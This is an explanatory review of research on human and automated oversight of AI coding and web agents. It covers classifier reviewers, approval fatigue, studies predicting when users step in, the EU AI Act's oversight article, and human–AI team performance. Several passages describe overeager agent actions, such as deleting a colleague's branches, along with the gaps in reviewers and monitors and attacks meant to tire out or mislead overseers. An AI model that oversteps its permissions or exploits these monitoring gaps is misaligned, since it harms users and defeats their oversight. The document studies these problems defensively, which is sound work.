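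*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone 720 times.

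OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer gets the agent's messages to the user and the results of its tools, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages and tool results because its classifier did worse on overeager actions when they were included. The companies used different models and tests, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's reviewer would also do better with less information.

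OpenAI treats consent more narrowly. If a user overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action and doesn't extend to similar actions later. This should keep one approval from being read as standing permission, but it also means more questions for the user.

In tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The first figure isn't directly comparable with the 83% that auto mode caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic while Anthropic's came from real sessions. The second was calculated as if every user approval were correct, so it doesn't measure whether the reviewer detects dangers that users miss. The reviewer is also never shown actions inside the sandbox, where an agent can still ruin the files it has permission to edit.

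### What a block means when danger is rare

Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each real catch. If 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous, auto mode stops about eight of them and misses two. It also stops 0.4% of the other 9,990, or about 40 harmless calls, so only about one block in six is correct. The table shows how that share changes with the number of dangerous calls, which Anthropic doesn't report.

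| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Dangerous calls stopped | Harmless calls stopped | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

If 10 calls were dangerous, the first stage alone would stop nine of them, along with about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage spares roughly 810 of those harmless calls but lets through one additional dangerous call. That seems a good trade for ordinary coding, though perhaps not for a system where one bad command could take down a bank. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

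If the software asked the user about every action it blocked, the right answer would be "go ahead" five times out of six, which would soon encourage people to approve without reading. Sending the agent back to try again avoids this, because a false alarm then leads to one retry without needing anyone's attention.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls on average. OpenAI's second limit depends less on how long the agent runs, because it stops the agent at 10 denials within the last 50 reviews. A classifier that misreads a request once is likely to misread it again, so false alarms probably aren't independent. If they were, three in a row would almost never happen. A person called in after three blocks needs to see what the agent was trying to do, because either the agent or the classifier could be at fault.

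The number of blocked actions is weak evidence that a reviewer is catching dangerous ones, because false alarms alone could produce similar numbers. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. OpenAI's seven denials could also be false alarms. If the reviewer denies 0.9% of the requests that users would approve, it would deny six or seven out of 720 even if none of them were dangerous.

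### Predicting when a user will step in

Neither product's reviewer adapts much to the person it works for, although the Magentic-UI study suggests that people differ considerably in how many questions they want. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to learn these differences from users' behaviour. Their dataset, CowCorpus, records 400 sessions in which 20 people used a web agent. Each person did 10 set tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used cars, and 10 of their own choice. The agent proposed each action, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

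People stepped in when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, when it went against their preferences, and when a website was too complicated for it. Some preferences came up only as the agent worked. People who asked for toothpaste, for example, might not think to name a brand until they saw the agent choosing one.

Guo and colleagues then grouped the users by how often they stepped in, how much of the work they did themselves, how late they did it and whether they handed control back:

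- Hands-off users rarely stepped in.
- Takeover users stepped in seldom and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier, for specific problems, and consistently handed control back.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show that these are the natural ones.

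To predict interventions, the researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on 1,247 steps. At each step, the model received the history so far, the current web page and the agent's proposed action, and answered "ask the user" or "continue". The correct answer was what the user had done. Hands-off users supplied no examples because they did not intervene. The researchers also made versions of LLaVA for the other three groups. Two of these did best on their own group, but the takeover version, trained on only 11 interventions, did worse on takeover users than the hands-on version did.

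Asking five steps too early can be almost as annoying as asking for no reason, so Guo and colleagues also scored the timing. For each real intervention, their formula is

σ(*h* − 0.2 × Σ*d*²)/σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

Here *h* is 1 if the model asked at exactly the right step and 0 otherwise, and *d* is how many steps too early each false alarm came. A perfect prediction scores 1. A single false alarm lowers this to 0.94 if it comes one step too early and to 0.02 if it comes five steps too early. The printed formula would give a model that never asks a score of 0.68, but Guo and colleagues report 0, so their calculation must penalise misses in some other way.

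The test had 251 steps, and users stepped in at 37 of them. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Model | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Step accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no extra training | 12 | 55 | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 8 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.303 |

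The fine-tuned Gemma has the same step accuracy as a model that never asks, because its eight false alarms cancel out its eight correct predictions. Its timing score is barely higher than Claude 4 Sonnet's, and it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Training did make it much less intrusive, with 8 false alarms to Claude's 55. Guo and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%, but these are percentage-point gains over the same two models before training, which were right less than a quarter of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet is also now an old model, and a current one might do better without special training.

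Guo and colleagues built such predictions into PlowPilot, a version of the web agent that asks only when it expects the user to step in. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the original agent. However, only four of the 16 had used the original, and people weren't randomly assigned to the two agents. The researchers combined these four with the 12 newcomers after finding no significant difference between the groups, but with only four people in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The ratings also measured how people felt about the agent, not whether it made fewer mistakes. It seems likely that people prefer fewer unnecessary questions.

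### When people do step in and when they should

Even if this model predicted the user perfectly, it would repeat the user's mistakes. When people overlook a problem, they don't step in, and the agent's decision to continue is then labelled as correct in the training data. In an Anthropic trial with 1,053 testers, people stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a model that predicted them perfectly would let the rest through. Personalising the model could make this worse, because a user who rarely steps in may be happy with the agent's choices or may not be looking, and the data would be the same in both cases.

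People also tend to notice problems late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents. In half of the runs, the decisive mistake had happened by step 7. The runs became impossible to rescue around step 12, but the first visible failure came around step 16. A model trained on people who react to visible failures would learn to request review about four steps too late.

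A user's past interventions are better evidence when the right answer is whatever the user prefers. If someone always takes over to choose the brand, the agent should probably ask them about brands. If six users don't want to approve items for a cart, the agent can stop asking those six. But whether a deletion would destroy a colleague's work doesn't depend on how closely the user likes to supervise, so fixed rules or a classifier should decide that for everyone.

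Zhao and colleagues trained on what happened after each action instead of on what the user did. A language model with access to the rest of the run labeled whether stepping in would have helped the agent finish the task. A second model, the "teacher", learned from these labels with the same access. The researchers then used the labels and the teacher to train HiSentinel, a small model that uses only the information available before the action. It can let the action run, send the agent back with advice, or pause so that a person can provide missing information or permission.

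With HiSentinel's help, an open-weight coding agent solved 22 of 50 software problems instead of 15. The researchers judged 45% of HiSentinel's 242 interventions helpful, 44% neutral and 11% harmful. The benefit of hindsight is less certain. With a teacher that had no access to later events, the agent solved 18 problems. But a technical change meant only to save computation also reduced the number solved with the full version from 22 to 18, so a difference of four could be noise.

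The records also don't show what would have happened if someone had stepped in, so the labels remain a model's judgement. "Helpful" here means helpful for finishing the task. An agent that tidied the server by deleting a colleague's branches would have finished its task, and the measure would not count the lost work.

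## Do people step in when they should?

Finding out what people miss requires planting a bad action and seeing who stops it. Anthropic did this in a trial it published in August 2026. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment built for the trial. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

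The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
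| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In the trial, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed (5%), although people often defend human review on the grounds that a person will notice what software misses. Having the testers review every command auto mode allowed would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might add more when the question is what the user meant, but the trial couldn't test this because the testers weren't working on their own projects.

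The reviewers had nothing to lose because they were working in a test environment. Some may have guessed that no command could do damage there, and a developer with a live database would probably read more carefully. The drop after 50 prompts may also partly reflect who got that far, since people who approve without reading reach the fiftieth prompt soonest. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the trial, in which a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

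Even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would stop 41% of such commands, less than half of auto mode's rate. At the rate Anthropic measured, people are about as good as the poor judge in the branch example, who was not worth asking at any level of risk.

### What do rejection rates show?

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts (7% in an earlier Anthropic count) but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which may well be true, but the two percentages aren't enough to establish it.

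A plan contains many decisions, so it gives people more to object to. If each step had an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, whether shown alone or in a plan, users would reject 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any step more carefully. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. If nearly all the single actions are harmless, 3% may be about the right share to reject. Anthropic planted dangerous commands only in action prompts, so its trial didn't measure how often people catch them in plans.

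Many users no longer see permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

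### How do experienced users supervise?

A low rejection rate would be less worrying if people supervised in some other way, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users do. It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

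Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. A turn without approval prompts probably also contains more actions, which gives users more chances to interrupt. Both rates are averages across users, so the extra interruptions do not necessarily come from the sessions with automatic approval.

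Users mostly interrupted for reasons other than stopping a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they give context or corrections in about three turns out of 100. The study doesn't show how many other turns needed a correction and didn't get one.

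Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Across all kinds of agents using Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

The agent itself stopped to ask more often as tasks got harder. Anthropic uses the phrase "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons, which can both be true. In the body of its article, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In the article's summary, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the comparison is with people. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

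Neither means that the agent hands over twice as many risky decisions. In 35% of its stops, it was offering a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it was seeking approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Why do people miss dangerous actions?

Approval fatigue happens when people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. Research on older kinds of automation suggests that people miss dangers because their attention declines, they trust the machine too much, or they lose track of the work.

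Vigilance became a research subject because British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth was asked in 1943 to study why. He had people watch a clock-like pointer for more than two hours, looking for occasional double steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

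*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth's studies found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention did not. In a later experiment, pausing for 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced it. These results suggest that breaks would help more than another warning to read every prompt carefully.

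Researchers still disagree about what changes when a reviewer starts missing dangers. In signal detection theory, each prompt gives the reviewer an impression of how dangerous it is. The impressions from harmless and dangerous prompts form two overlapping bell curves, and the reviewer rejects anything above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. Misses can increase because the curves move closer together, lowering sensitivity, or because the cut-off rises. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that the reviewer stops looking for part of the time.

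Anthropic's trial lacks a false-alarm rate, which would help to distinguish between these. Suppose the testers began by rejecting 17% of dangerous prompts and 3% of harmless ones (the 3% is borrowed from ordinary use). Their sensitivity would then be 0.93. Each of the following changes would reduce the 17% to 5%, but would affect harmless prompts differently.

| What changed | Harmless prompts rejected after the change |
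|---|---|
| Sensitivity fell to 0.24 | 3% |
| The cut-off rose | 0.5% |
| The reviewer stopped reading 71% of prompts | 0.9% |

In the first case, the prompts need to show the danger more clearly. In the second, reviewers need to be more willing to say no, and in the third, they need breaks or fewer prompts. Unlike the watchers of Mackworth's clock, reviewers have to click each time, and clicking yes lets the work continue, so habit may matter more for them.

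Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. Someone with this bias may read the whole command, notice that it looks odd, and assume the agent has a good reason for it. This bias may partly explain why people in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with so many of the fictional AI's wrong answers. Deciding what the agent should do before seeing its proposal might cure the bias, but taking a break wouldn't.

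The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who have been watching a task instead of doing it. When something goes wrong, they first have to work out what is happening. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as a shift from active participation to passive processing of information. It cites research in which developers using coding agents became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble fixing even simple problems.

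The length of an agent's turns roughly indicates how much a person might have to catch up on. The median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds, but the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. If an agent acts every ten seconds, a developer who returns after 45 minutes has 270 actions to understand. If the agent keeps working during the two minutes she spends reading, she falls another 12 behind. Pausing the agent first would at least stop the backlog from growing.

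### Would asking less often help?

A system that asks its reviewer more questions can be less safe if each question tires the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewer fatigue, not a study of real people.

The rates from Anthropic's trial show how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous and spread evenly. If it asks about every action, and the reviewer stops 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she stops about 0.3 a day. If software instead picks 25 actions for her to review, including four of the five dangerous ones, and she still stops 17% of the dangerous ones she sees, she stops about 0.7 a day. That is about twice as many with a twentieth of the prompts, but more than four dangerous actions a day still go through.

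People can do much better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, one relied on an automatic reviewer, and one wrote standing rules that set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

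People who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. It probably helped that the prompts described the actions in plain language, that there were only 18 actions, and that seven of them were overreach. Anthropic's testers had a single planted danger to find in a whole session. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which the share of trials with a target varied from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

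Asking fewer questions was not enough by itself. The group with standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but stopped only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 54% for the automatic reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but the three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't isolate the cause.

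### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage outlasts the session. They start from an irony that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare failure that needs a human. A developer who hands all her debugging to an agent may get worse at spotting the agent's bugs, and someone who learned to program with agents may never have learned how.

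They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if nobody intends it to. The next overseers then find it even harder to notice problems.

The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and reduced critical thinking, self-reports, and early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Much of this evidence comes from work other than supervising agents. The drop from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, and a break might reverse it. To show that overseeing agents does lasting harm to people's ability to detect problems, researchers would have to measure the same people's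 detection rates over months, ideally comparing them with a group that did the work without agents.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the companies that develop agents and the organisations that use them:

- Add friction at important moments. A reviewer might record her own decision before seeing the agent's, or answer the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- Save attention for decisions that need judgement, by limiting what the agent may do alone, grouping related actions into one review and having software make the routine checks.
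- Measure the reviewing. It's a warning sign if people spend less time on each review but approve as much as before, or if they miss errors planted to test them.
- Keep people's skills up with regular work without the agent, and protect their attention with breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Choose reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it, and remove output targets that discourage scrutiny.

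Breaks have the best support, from the vigilance experiments. Planted errors also look promising, because a reviewer who hears how well she did gets the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers. Planting errors makes problems more common, which should make her more willing to say no, but also lead her to raise more false alarms. An employer could use the results to judge staff, however, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to workplace surveillance. Friction also has a commercial cost, since early evidence suggests that users like systems less when they discourage over-reliance.

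Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests some adaptation, but it isn't evidence that those users catch more mistakes.

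Others expect better tools or better-aligned models to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools help, but point out that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. Training models on people's preferences won't reliably solve the problem either if those people already approve too easily.

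Still, harm can fall while oversight gets worse. Suppose a reviewer stops half of an agent's bad actions. If a new version takes half as many bad actions but the reviewer, now less alert, stops only a fifth of them, total harm still falls by 20%. These numbers are invented, and the rarer mistakes might be more serious. So whether Mitchell and colleagues are right to expect trouble depends on whether people get worse at supervising faster than agents get better.

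### Reviewing plans, boundaries and outcomes

Another response is to stop asking people to approve each action. Anthropic argues that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments not to require approval of every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. These companies sell agents and gain from fewer interruptions, but the trial results support them on this point.

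Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name three oversight practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. Reviewing a plan is a form of steering, since it lets a person change the work before it starts. But the summary a person reads is a natural target for attackers. The Singapore report cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

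Boundaries work even when nobody is paying attention. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% of the planted commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, though this limits what the agents can do. Yan's results suggest that ordinary users won't set firm limits themselves, so someone else may have to choose the defaults.

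Checking outcomes works for mistakes that people can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls by agents using its models are irreversible. If that rate held for the agent that takes 500 actions a day, asking only about irreversible actions would mean four questions a day. A person could consider each one carefully, provided the software correctly identifies which actions are irreversible.

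Mitchell and colleagues also recommend grouped reviews and limits on what agents may do alone. The two positions differ most on what people should do with the time they save. If reviewers need to keep their skills, they must spend some of that time doing the work without the agent, even when the agent would do it faster.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

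- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

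None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in education, employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or toys. An amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under the employment category, but a coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can delete files.

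Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, so overseers can review plans and outcomes instead. It also doesn't specify what share of dangerous actions overseers must catch. A provider could teach them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they might still miss most of those actions. Mackworth's finding that urging had no effect is a reason to doubt that awareness alone will help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the bias's other causes, design and context.

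The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could still have force, but regulators need a way to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. A version of Anthropic's trial could check it if an independent tester ran the trial during the overseers' ordinary work, including late in a shift, and also counted the harmless actions they stopped.

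## Do teams of people and agents do better work?

Besides stopping an agent's bad actions, a person may know what the result is for, notice a weak argument or have a better idea. But she can also slow the agent down or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether the two do better work together depends on what we compare them with.

The easiest standard for a team to beat is the person working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call beating this standard "human augmentation". One can also compare the team with the AI alone. The hardest standard is the better of the two working alone, and a team that beats it shows "human–AI synergy". They illustrate the difference with an earlier study in which people did several tasks with the help of an AI system that was right 73% of the time.

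| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the AI would have been more accurate alone than the two were together. On the birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

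A team's score depends on how people choose when they and the AI disagree. If the two make mistakes independently, and the team is right whenever both are, then exactly one of them is right on about 48% of the hotel reviews. To reach the team's score, people must have picked the right side in about 60% of these cases, while always siding with the AI would have been right in 69%. By the same reasoning, they picked the right side in about 86% of such cases with the birds, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

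The right standard for judging a team depends on the decision. If the law requires a person to make the final choice, it is enough to know whether she does better with the AI than without it. If an employer could hand the whole task to the AI, it is fairer to compare the team with either the person or the AI working alone, whichever does better, and to count the person's time as well.

### What earlier studies found

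Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. A *g* of 0.5 means the team did better by half a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
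| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Teams usually do better than the person alone, but not better than whichever of the person or the agent does better alone. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Results also varied greatly between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

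These experiments predate today's agents. In more than 95% of them, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they show very little about whether dividing the work helps.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They found much the same pattern. Teams did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). However, only 171 of the results included the AI alone, and the second gap shrank to −0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments.

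AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The analysis covers chatbots as well as agents, and it excludes preprints, where much of the work on agents appears first. We have to look at individual studies to see what happens when the AI can act on the work itself.

### Pairs that made advertisements

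In the largest of these experiments, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace, where both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to act. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. Participants weren't told what their partner was until afterwards, but 94.5% of those with an agent guessed correctly.

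People working with an agent produced 50% more ads each than people working with a human partner. Independent raters scored the text of the agent group's ads 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The agent group's ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times, and the two groups' ads did about equally well.

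The 50% figure is per person. The published figures imply that a pair of people made about 7.7 ads together, while a person with an agent made about 5.8. Using an agent looks worthwhile if the second person could have been doing something else. But no one worked alone in the experiment, so it can't show that the agent made anyone more productive. Some of the difference may also come from not having to wait for a partner, since both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission.

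The experiment tested whether an agent is a good substitute for a colleague, which is useful to know. It didn't test an agent alone either, so it doesn't show whether a person and an agent should work together at all.

### Agents that talk to users and agents that work alone

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison with an agent working alone. The agents planned trips, wrote the related-work section of a research paper, or analysed tables of data. An autonomous agent received the request and did the job. A collaborative agent could also message its user or wait, and the user could edit the work at any time.

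In the real-user part of the study, 99 people worked with a collaborative agent built on GPT-4o in a total of 150 sessions. Users preferred the joint result to the autonomous agent's for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections.

These numbers are encouraging, but the autonomous agent had only the original request. Someone planning a trip might mention halfway through that she wants to visit a particular museum, and the autonomous agent had no chance to learn this. The win rates therefore partly measure how much users left out of their requests. People may also like a plan more because they helped shape it. The study had no group of people working alone, so it can't show synergy.

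Shao and colleagues also ran the tasks with a language model playing the user. Agents that collaborated with this simulated user often produced better finished work than agents working alone, but they finished less often within the 30-step limit. With GPT-4o, the average score for completed travel plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67, while the share of plans completed fell from 87% to 74%. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average falls from 0.52 to 0.49. Scored this way, the version designed to plan its communication beat the autonomous agent in only five of the 12 combinations of model and task, and never in data analysis.

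Real users always got a finished result because they made sure the work was completed. This contribution took time and attention that the win rates don't include.

### Five weeks with the same agent

Both of those studies used a single session per task. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams that worked with an agent called Alex Ivy over five weeks; 48 of the students agreed to the use of their data. In each session, the teams discussed a problem in a chat for about ten minutes. The agent spoke when triggered, for example when a group agreed too quickly or one member had gone quiet, and took only about 30% of the turns.

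Nine teams had a version of the agent that challenged their ideas, and the other eight had one that encouraged quieter members. Students rated the encouraging agent less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that had it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at the start and higher at the end.

These results don't establish that encouragement takes time to work, because the teams that found the agent least helpful improved most and may have bonded over their annoyance with it. The collaboration score was an average of just three survey questions. The researchers changed both versions of the agent after the first session, and the change may have helped one version more than the other. They left out one session because of a technical fault and another because its instructions were much longer.

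Every team in the study had an agent, and the study didn't measure the quality of the teams' work. It therefore shows how people's view of a team changes over time, but not whether the agent improved the team.

### What the studies show about the three problems

The three studies include a few observations relevant to whether the team agreed on a goal, whether people could anticipate the agent, and whether the right member took over, but none was designed to test these questions.

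| Study | Agreement on the goal | Anticipating the agent | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral | Not measured, though both partners had the same instructions | Not measured | The agent wrote 58% of the text, and the person submitted every ad |
| Shao and colleagues | Not measured directly, but users added wishes during the work | Not measured, but communication failed in 65% of sessions with real users | 21–32% of users' actions changed the work directly |
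| Nixon and colleagues | Not measured | Most students could identify the agent's role at the end | Not applicable, since the agent only took part in the chat |

Some agents in *Collaborative Gym* didn't tell the user what they were doing or when they had finished. In one session, an agent got stuck in a loop and neither asked for help at the right time nor used the user's suggestion. An observer could count this as a failure to share a goal, to communicate or to hand over, because these problems overlap.

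We also can't tell from these studies whether people took over at the right times. A user who rewrites a paragraph may be correcting a mistake or making one. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this with planted defects in an experiment where 36 people did programming tasks with an agent. Participants were often very confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some ran checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it. High satisfaction with a team's work is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked it properly.

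### Dividing the work

The second analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with the person alone or with the better of the person and the AI working separately. The finding is suggestive, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to divide.

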